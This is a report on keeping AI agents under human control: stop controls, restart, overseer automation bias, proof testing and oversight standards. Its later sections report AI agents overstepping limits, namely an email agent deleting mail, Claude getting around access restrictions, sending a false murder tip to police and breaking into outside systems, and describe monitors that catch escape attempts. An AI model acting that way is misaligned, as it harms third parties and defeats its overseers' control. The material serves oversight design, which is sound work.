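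In other systems, a false stop can injure someone. A forklift that brakes hard with a raised load may tip it onto a bystander. If a hospital's system for ranking emergency patients shuts down by mistake during the busiest hour of the night, nurses have to rank the patients by hand. Such systems need more than one threshold. A lower one could alert a person or slow the system down, and a higher one could halt it.

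The easiest improvement is usually to make the stop milder. If the limit only holds payments for a clerk to release, a false alarm delays them by a few minutes, whereas a limit that ends every task for good forces staff to start the work again. A mild stop also makes people more willing to use the manual control. Knight's router handled about one percent of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted customers' orders. The SEC's order does not mention whether anyone hesitated for that reason, but someone probably considered it.

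### Fallback and restart

While the agent is off, somebody has to pay the urgent bills through a bank connection that doesn't depend on the agent. It helps to decide in advance which bills are urgent, and these probably include wages and taxes.

The fallback can cause duplicate payments after a restart. If the clerk pays twelve vendors by hand on Monday and the agent restarts on Tuesday with the same invoices in its queue, it will pay them again unless someone has marked them as paid. The restart procedure should therefore begin by comparing the queue with the bank statement.

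Under ISO 13850, the instructions for a machine must include an inspection before anyone resets the emergency stop. For an agent, the inspection has to find the cause, or at least rule out that the same thing will happen in the first five minutes after a restart. The agent's assurances are worthless for this purpose. Yue's agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but a promise in a chat log can be lost in the next compaction, just as the original instruction was. The operator has to change something outside the model, for example by making the mail program check for an approval before it lets the agent delete mail.

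Staff should make that change while the agent is off, since Knight's experience shows that a live repair can make a problem worse. They should also check whether the model is still the same, because the supplier may have altered or replaced it in the meantime, as happened with Fable 5 in June. Staff can then restart the agent with new credentials and a low payment cap, and have a clerk approve each payment for the first day or two. If that goes well, the company can raise the cap in steps.

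## Giving overseers the skill, time and authority to intervene

When the invoice agent restarts with a clerk approving each payment, the clerk becomes the company's main protection against another fault. To stop a bad payment, the clerk has to notice it, understand what is wrong with it, and have the time and permission to act. The clerk also has to believe that reasonably stopping a payment won't lead to a reprimand, because someone who expects a reprimand will wait until they are sure.

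*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, distinguishes errors that nobody notices, errors that someone notices but can't stop in time, and attempted stops that don't restore human control. Yue's trouble with the email agent was of the last kind, and a better stop control would have solved it. An agent from Lovable, an app-building company, made an error of the first kind. It wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the check went into more than 170 apps. A better stop control wouldn't have helped there, because nobody noticed the error.

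### Noticing the problem

Many agents ask for permission before they act, and people mostly give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

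Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it used the experiment to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had little at stake, because they were not working on their own projects. But this doesn't explain why they became less careful during the session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone shows little, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more informative because it shows that they object when a question comes up rarely and requires judgment.

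*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices approved actions this way more often than the others, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. Whatever the reason, an operator shouldn't expect much from emailing incident reports to its staff.

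A clerk who checks every figure on an invoice might still approve a request to change the vendor's bank details without reading it. The company could let small payments to long-standing accounts go through without a prompt, which would give the clerk more reason to read the prompts that remain. It could also show any change of bank details on a separate screen.

People also miss errors when they are looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't reveal, and the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

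In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the minimum, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a bill. A test with a refund or a careful reading of the code would have exposed the fault, but rerunning the same example might not have. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault 35 times and failed to recognise it in five of those cases.

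The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Practice may explain some of the increase. Seeing a failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from just six people. Still, regularly showing overseers what they missed would take an operator little effort.

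### Understanding what the system did

Skill at the task seems to help more than familiarity with AI. In the same experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. The groups are small, but on this evidence the invoice company should choose an overseer who knows accounts payable over one who is familiar with AI. It should also let that person process some invoices by hand so that the skill doesn't fade.

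Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. They averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half, and the adjusted difference was 14 points.

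The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. Half of the cases also contained errors, a far higher rate than any useful product would have.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, next to each recommendation, a traffic-light rating based on the average judgment of three unrelated models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The invoice company could have a second model rate each payment, though this would help only with faults the two models don't share.

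Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

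Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks close to their real work. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. In a trial in real medical practice, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians who had a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that did not differ detectably from those of physicians without one. The physicians with the chatbot were probably not copying its assessments, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

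It may help if people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's advice. Members of the public then switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at the US Military Academy at 3.9%. Both rates are far below those in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the order alone. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin suggests the same order for judges, who would enter their reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score. A clerk could likewise type in the amount from a large invoice before seeing the agent's figure.

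A clearer display of an agent's work may not make overseers much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new display tested on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. In the same project, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. An operator that pays extra for a readable activity log may therefore get faster reviews without more accurate ones.

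Rejecting a payment should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If "Approve" is one click and "Reject" opens a form with six compulsory fields, reviewers will approve some payments they should reject.

### How long it takes to regain control

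Much of the research on how quickly people can take over from an automated system concerns cars. Takeover time is the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, and averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail, so a car designed around the average would leave slower drivers without enough time.

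A driver needs time to regain control after touching the wheel. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers put their hands on the wheel after 1.3 to 2.6 seconds on average, but took more than four seconds to reach a safe position on the road.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) found something similar on real roads. In 2,031 of the 16,446 takeovers it collected from 364 drivers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these events, the time left before impact fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. Drivers often take over because a conflict is already developing, and braking needs a moment to work, so this doesn't mean they made matters worse.

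Some products don't allow even the average takeover time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested two vehicles that prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane, which is too little time however well the driver is trained.

Longer warnings help up to a point. According to Liang and colleagues, results improve when drivers have more time than they need, and get worse when they have far too much, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They propose a simple rule:

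time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

The rule also applies to office software, but the times are much longer. The clerk has to see the alert, open the agent's records and work out which payments are wrong. Suppose drills show that half the staff act within three minutes, but one in ten needs more than twelve. If the company holds suspicious payments for three minutes, its overseers will be too late about half the time. A fifteen-minute hold would give most of them enough time, with a small buffer. If a payment can't wait that long, the company needs an automatic limit, for the same reason that Knight did.

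Overseers also need enough time to check the agent's work. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairs. If the invoice agent prepares 240 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, the checks fill an eight-hour day, and a clerk who also answers the phone will have to skip some. Wu and colleagues report that many developers had a lighter workload with agents but still found supervising them mentally demanding, so the company should count supervision as work when it plans shifts.

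### Blame and the decision to stop

An overseer should often stop a system that turns out to be working properly. In the earlier example, the faulty invoice agent sent out €8,000 a minute, and a false stop cost about €200. Suppose the clerk suspects a fault and would know for certain after waiting one more minute. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, stopping now is the better choice when

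*p* × €8,000 > (1 − *p*) × €200

which holds when *p* is above about 2.4%. The clerk should therefore stop the agent even if there is only one chance in forty that something is wrong. At that threshold, nearly all of the clerk's stops will be false alarms. A manager who demands an explanation for each one will soon have a clerk who waits.

Waiting can be dangerous for the clerk too. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a system's failure tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

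One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display the water level in the steam generator tank, so the staff estimated it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

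The staff made the accident worse, as Elish accepts. But the designers had given them misleading instruments, and for weeks managers had tolerated the pipe problem that set off the accident. This was also a harmful override, because the staff had full authority to intervene but the wrong information. An operator that gives overseers the authority to intervene without accurate displays could make its system less safe.

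In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin regards the distraction as the predictable result of asking a person to watch a mostly reliable system. Even if the driver also behaved badly, a company that can predict the lapse should at least rotate its staff, give them something active to do, and rehearse failures with them.

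Some overseers can be blamed whatever they decide. Htin points out that a social worker who overrides a child-welfare algorithm before a tragedy will be accused of ignoring the data, while one who follows a biased algorithm will be accused of enforcing its bias.

### Do oversight rules ask too much?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. First, people can't reliably do the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the person who is supposedly checking, and the agency and its vendor can later blame that person. Washington State, for example, allows some government uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". If the reviewers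 can't recognise a false match, this rule legitimises the system without making it safer.

The recent experiments partly support Green. Refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands is a poor safeguard, but catching 57% of hidden faults, as the advanced programmers did, is a useful one. People's performance depends heavily on the task and on who they are. Green's argument also concerns human judgment on individual decisions as the algorithm makes them. It is much weaker against a power to shut the whole system down once a pattern of errors has appeared.

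One response is to have people keep the rare decisions that need judgment and leave the routine checks to software. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it let through. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even after improvements, the automated check missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had built to defeat it. Somebody also has to oversee the check, although that may take less attention than reviewing fifty prompts an hour.

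Green proposes institutional review. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A private company has no comparable public review, but it could require the same evidence from whoever proposes the agent and leave the decision to someone who doesn't gain from the savings.

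*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses measuring oversight directly. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. The arrangement in Anthropic's experiment would have passed such a checklist, because every tester could refuse the dangerous command, yet 86% of them approved the command. A measured test gives overseers a system with known errors and counts how many they catch. Such a test takes money and expertise, and the result may not hold for another office or after a software update.

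Measurement is the most important of these replies because the other two depend on it. People need to know what overseers catch before they can assign tasks sensibly or approve an oversight plan based on evidence.

### Approving, watching or sampling

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three usual positions for an overseer. An overseer "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. An operator can use samples for that review.

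| Way of overseeing | Conditions that suit it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Few actions, each serious or hard to undo, with time to examine it | Frequent prompts that are nearly always harmless |
| Watching and interrupting | Harm that builds up slowly enough for a person to halt it, with good alerts | Fast harm; long quiet periods |
| Reviewing samples | Many similar decisions that the operator can correct later | Rare errors; single errors that do serious damage |

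The invoice company could use all three. The clerk would approve every instant payment above a set amount and every payment to a new account, because nobody can reverse those payments. An alert would call in the clerk if the agent made payments unusually often. Ledger entries are easy to correct, so somebody would check a sample of them once a week.

As people gain experience with an agent, they often move from approving its actions to watching it work. Wu and colleagues cite Claude Code records in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. This change may be sensible as long as the agent's actions are reversible and the user is actually watching.

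Catching rare errors takes a large random sample. If 1% of the ledger entries are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one error. The company would need to check about 300 entries for a 95% chance of finding one, assuming the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer recognises only 39% of them, as the participants did with hidden faults, that chance falls to about 69%.

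### Putting the authority in writing

Article 26 of the AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to give overseers authority and support, and a written statement is the easiest way for any operator to do it. Knight's staff had no such guidance when their router ran out of control. One page is enough for the invoice company, and it should settle the following points:

- The people on each shift who may stop the agent, with a deputy for each, and software permissions that match.
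- The controls they may use without asking anyone, from holding one payment to shutting down the whole agent.
- The grounds for a stop. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and certain signs, such as a second payment for the same invoice, oblige them to act.
- Any cases in which a sudden stop is unsafe, and what to do instead.
- The person to call afterwards, and the person who decides on the restart. A sales manager who is annoyed about a late payment can't order the clerk to turn the agent back on.
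- The working hours set aside for oversight, which don't count against the clerk's other targets.
- Protection from discipline or loss of pay for a stop made in good faith, even if nothing was wrong, and for missing an error that most people miss in tests.

The part addressed to the clerk should be short enough to remember late on a Saturday night: "If you think something may be wrong, stop the agent. You don't need permission, and you won't be in trouble if you're mistaken." If a false alarm delays the wages, the company has to keep its promise not to punish the clerk.

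## Testing the control and keeping it in working order

A clerk with written permission to stop the invoice agent also needs a stop control that works. The best evidence that it works is a recent test on the live system, on a busy day, by the people who would use the control in an emergency. A successful demonstration at installation is poor evidence, because the company may have changed the agent a dozen times since.

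Testing the live system matters because a copy may differ from it. Knight could have rehearsed a shutdown on a test copy with eight matching servers and learned nothing about the one live server that didn't match. The load during the test matters because a stop that takes a second with three open tasks may take minutes with three hundred if the software cancels them one by one. Who runs the test also matters because the engineer who built the control will find it faster than the weekend clerk, so the engineer's time is a poor estimate of the clerk's.

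A live test can cause harm. The invoice company can limit this risk by having the agent pay small sums into another of the company's accounts on a day when no wages are due. Other operators have fewer options. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, note that deliberately upsetting an industrial process to test its safety equipment is often impractical or dangerous. The operator of an AI system that doses chlorine may have to test the stop on a simulator and rehearse the handover separately, during planned maintenance.

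### A test plan for the invoice agent

The company should write down its pass marks before the test, since afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever result it got. The marks below are only examples.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to halt | Set off the alert without warning the clerk on duty, and time it until the bank accepts the agent's last payment | Four minutes or less |
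| Share of processes halted | List the open tasks, queued payments, helper agents and valid credentials beforehand, then count what is still active | All of them |
| State of the data | Compare the ledger with the bank's records for every payment in progress | No payment missing, doubled or wrongly recorded |
| Fallback | Have staff pay the day's urgent bills while the agent is off | All paid before the bank's cut-off time |
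| Restart | Bring the agent back with the same invoices in its queue | No bill paid twice |

The company should time a shutdown test until the last payment goes out, because a screen can display "stopped" while payments continue. It should record which processes kept running as well as how many, because the percentage halted can mislead. If 49 of 50 processes stop but the fiftieth is the payment queue, payments continue.

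People's reaction times vary widely, so one good result proves little. The company should repeat the drill with different staff on different shifts and look at the slowest times as well as the average.

### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies only to the system as it was when tested. A new model version may divide its work among more helper agents or retry actions that the surrounding program has refused, so the company should test again whether the stop halts everything. A new tool gives the agent another way to act. If the company connects the agent to an instant payment network, a stop that blocks only the old bank connection no longer stops all payments. A new permission can be worse, because an agent that can manage user accounts may be able to change its own stop control.

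Some changes happen outside the agent, such as when the bank alters its interface, the supplier replaces the model, or the only clerk who has practised the procedure leaves. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to test oversight again, but do not specify how often. The size of the test could depend on the change. A new clerk needs a drill, a new payment tool requires the whole test plan, and correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions probably requires no test.

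### How a rarely used control fails unnoticed

If the agent loses its connection to the mailbox, somebody will notice within hours because invoices stop arriving, but nothing in a normal working day will show that the stop switch has lost its connection to the bank. The switch's password may have expired, or the emergency number may belong to someone who has left the organization. Safety engineers look for such hidden failures with periodic checks called proof tests.

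For a single control, a simple approximation relates the risk to how often the operator tests it:

average chance of failure on demand ≈ hidden failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula appears in *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The formula divides by two because a fault can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

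Suppose the stop control develops 0.1 hidden failures a year. With yearly tests, the chance that it fails when someone needs it is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5% (one emergency in 20). With monthly tests, the chance is 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.4% (one in 240).

The formula assumes that faults arise at a steady rate, and that this rate multiplied by the time between tests is small. With one hidden failure a year and yearly tests, the formula gives 50%, while the exact figure is about 37%. The formula also assumes that staff repair faults almost as soon as they find them, and that emergencies are rare. HSE limits it to controls that people need no more than once a year, and no more than twice as often as they test them. Finally, the fault and the emergency have to be independent, which they aren't if one cloud outage can disrupt both the agent and its stop switch.

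The formula also assumes that every test reveals every hidden fault, which Gabriel and colleagues call "overly optimistic for many applications". HSE shows the effect with made-up figures for a safety valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year. If the plant tests the valve fully every four years, the average chance of failure is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which can reveal a little over half the failures, lowers it to 1.5%. But even an hourly partial test couldn't bring it below 1.4%, because the remaining faults would go undetected until the next full test.

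The invoice company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a clerk presses the stop button every month and sees the agent halt, but nobody checks the payments queued at the bank until the yearly test. If the monthly press can reveal 0.06 of the 0.1 faults a year, the chance of failure is

(0.06 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.04 × 1 ÷ 2) = 0.0025 + 0.02 = 2.25%

This risk is more than five times the risk with a complete monthly test. Adding the queue to the monthly test would reduce it, but pressing the button every week would hardly help.

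### Where the formula breaks down for software

Software doesn't wear out the way a valve does. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on the mathematics of safety software, explains that the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is meant mainly for hardware, with its proof tests and repair times. For software that runs only on demand, the chapter considers a model in which the chance of failure is the same each time, however often the software has run. In that model, more frequent testing reduces the risk only if a test exposes a fault that somebody then fixes.

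For example, a stop command might fail whenever more than 500 tasks are open. If the company tests it only on Sundays, when few tasks are open, it will pass for years and then fail on a busy Friday. A second stop button that runs the same code would fail too. The company needs to test the command with more than 500 tasks open.

Many faults in an agent's stop control fall between these two cases. Passwords expire, addresses change and staff leave, and the formula gives a rough idea of how often to check for these problems. Code errors usually appear when something is changed, so the best time to test for them is after each change, under varied conditions.

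The failure rate of 0.1 a year is also a guess, and a company with one agent can't do much better. If it finds no hidden fault in a year of thorough tests, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, at 95% confidence. The company would need 30 such years to support a figure of 0.1. The formula is useful for choosing between monthly and yearly tests, but the company shouldn't present the resulting percentage to an auditor as a measurement.

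### Checklists and measured tests

An auditor can check much of this by asking questions, but a completed checklist doesn't show how well the overseers perform. Langer and colleagues point out that the checklist could also grow without end, since an auditor might want items on the overseer's skills or the longest permitted shift.

The researchers also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if the audit relies on reasons the operator made up afterwards. Measured tests are harder to explain away but cost more, so the researchers suggest, as one compromise, starting with a checklist and adding measured tests where its results are unclear.

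For a stop control, the operator should run the measured test anyway. The result is clear because the payments either stopped or continued, and the test may take no more than an afternoon. Overrides are harder to test. An operator who wants to know whether reviewers catch unfair rejections by a CV-screening system first has to decide which rejections were unfair, and Langer and colleagues note that the definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once.

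Wrong payments are easier to define. The invoice company could mix 20 false invoices, payable to its own account, into a month's work. It would tell staff beforehand that such tests happen, but not when. If the clerk catches 15, the measured rate is 75%, though with so few invoices the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. That is precise enough to show that the clerk's check is worth having, but not to rank two clerks.

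### What the standards ask for

The most specific published guidance is *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a voluntary technical specification from the two main international standards bodies. It is for organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. It covers how a controller observes and changes a system's state, how control passes between the two, what resources the transfer takes, and how to handle uncertainty during it.

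ISO/IEC TS 8200 has a clause on checking controllability through functional tests, non-functional tests and retrospective validation, and its annexes contain examples of the documentation. For the invoice agent, a functional test would show whether the stop works, and a non-functional test might show how quickly it works under load. The specification does not define who the controller is, so the company has to decide.

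The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, calls for mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. It also calls for people who know that they are responsible for doing this. It doesn't set a maximum halt time or a test interval, so an operator could follow it and still have a shutdown control that is slow or untested.

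The European standard closest to Article 14, EN 18229-3 on human oversight, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, dates the draft to August 7, 2026, with a German comment period that ended on October 7. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice on the same draft, describes both requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. An operator that buys a finished system may therefore find more in the draft about what to ask the supplier than about its own duties. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

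Two more drafts cover logs, which a reviewer needs to reconstruct a test. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Its international counterpart had reached the final draft stage by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *AI system logging* (2025) lists June 14, 2027 as the publication date for the European adoption of the international draft.

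A company can use these drafts as advice, but following them gives it no legal protection yet. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), that protection starts when the EU's Official Journal cites the finished standard.

### When nobody raises the alarm

The test plan above starts with an alarm, but a real failure may not trigger one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, or got around access restrictions on real websites. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that in most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

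Claude Haiku 4.5 made the false tip on the night of July 18, while an automated process was having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other things, but did not rule out submitting forms.

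An Anthropic AI model sent Philadelphia police a fake murder tip, which was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and shut down the process responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

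Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to notify the police. The company could evidently shut the process down once it knew, so a faster stop control would have made almost no difference. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, which seems fair for a tip that went to spam. But an invoice agent that sent one wrong payment of €400 a day for 72 days would lose €28,800 without coming near a cap of 30 payments in ten minutes.

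Searching the records later can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did) for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic found the fourth only after coming across those transcripts in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Most operators could not run a search that large, but most would also have fewer records to check.

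A better arrangement has detection trigger the stop directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. In tests, its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. That is encouraging, but a harder test would use cases the developers didn't already know.

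The invoice company should therefore add a sixth measure to its plan, the time from the first wrong action to the alarm. It could plant a changed bank account for an invented vendor, again with the money going to the company itself, and see how long it takes someone to notice. If nobody has noticed after a week, the company should improve its detection before it spends anything on stopping the system faster.

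### Records to ask a company for

A reviewer might be an internal auditor, an insurer or a public authority. For the invoice agent, the reviewer should ask for:

- the test plan and its pass marks, with a date that shows the company wrote them before the test;
- the result of every test, including the failures, with the repair and the retest that followed;
- the bank's timestamps for the last payments, which are better evidence than the agent's own log;
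- the model version, tools and permissions at each test, and a list of every change since;
- who took part, on which shift, and how long each person took;
- how many planted errors the overseers caught;
- every real stop and false alarm, with the time from the first wrong action to the alarm;
- the last occasion when staff did the work by hand, and what went wrong at the restart.

A reviewer can pick a recent change from the company's list of changes and ask to see the test that followed it. Three years without a failed test may mean the control works well or the tests are too easy, and the details of the tests should show which. If the company tests yearly, it also needs to keep the underlying logs for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems, or the logs from one test will be gone before the next is due.

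## How far the operator must actively help

The first person to notice that an AI system has gone wrong may have no way to stop it. A vendor may see from a bank statement that the invoice company has paid the same bill four times, or a firefighter may find a driverless taxi stopped in front of a fire engine, but both may have to phone the operator and wait. In the United States and England, the general law does not require a business to rescue strangers, but the business usually has to act when its own system is putting them in physical danger. California has gone further by requiring robotaxi companies, since July 2026, to answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds.

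### Six levels of help

Suppose a warehouse robot pins a visitor against a shelf. At the very least, the staff can keep out of the way while a bystander pulls the robot off. The company may also have fitted a stop button, with a label explaining how to use it. The company can answer calls to the phone number on the label, halt the robot from its control room when the caller asks, or send a mechanic to free the visitor.

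| Level of help | What the law usually requires | What good practice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Not obstructing an intervention | Care not to keep away someone who would otherwise have helped | Checking that locks and logins don't shut out people who could stop the system |
| Supplying a control | A control where a statute, a contract or reasonable care calls for one | A stop that bystanders can reach wherever the system could hurt them |
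| Explaining the control | Instructions or training where a statute says so, and warnings of hidden dangers | A label that a frightened stranger can follow |
| Answering a call | Rarely anything, outside special rules such as California's | A staffed number during all the hours the system runs |
| Acting on the caller's behalf | Reasonable care to stop the operator's own system once staff know it is endangering someone | Permission to stop first and check the story afterwards |
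| Sending someone | Rarely anything; for California robotaxis, a duty from July 2028 | A technician or tow firm within reach of any machine that can get stuck |

Acting on a caller's behalf is difficult because the caller may be lying. The invoice company can hold payments on the word of any plausible caller, since an unnecessary hold does it little harm. It should never release a payment or change a vendor's bank details on a caller's word, because fraudsters phone with those requests. A robotaxi company has less freedom, since moving a car at a stranger's request could send it into a fire scene. It needs to know in advance which callers have authority.

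### When the law requires a rescue

American courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. Under section 314 of the second edition (1965), realising that somebody needs help does not by itself oblige a person to give it. Section 37 of the third edition keeps this rule for those who did not create the risk. So if someone's AI agent is emptying their bank account, a software firm with no connection to the agent may legally ignore their request for help, even if its engineers could fix the problem in a minute.

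English law starts from the same position. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that even a fire brigade has no duty in negligence to answer a call. But it held one brigade liable because an officer had ordered the sprinklers in a burning building turned off, which made the fire worse. A helper who does damage can therefore be liable where someone who never came would not be. A control-room worker who tries to free the pinned visitor and drives the robot the wrong way would be in a similar position to that officer.

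The exceptions cover much of what operators do. A business that has created a danger must deal with it, and under section 39 of the third Restatement this can apply even if the business did nothing wrong at the outset. If the robot's sensor failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, the warehouse company may not be to blame for pinning the visitor, but it must still take reasonable care to release them.

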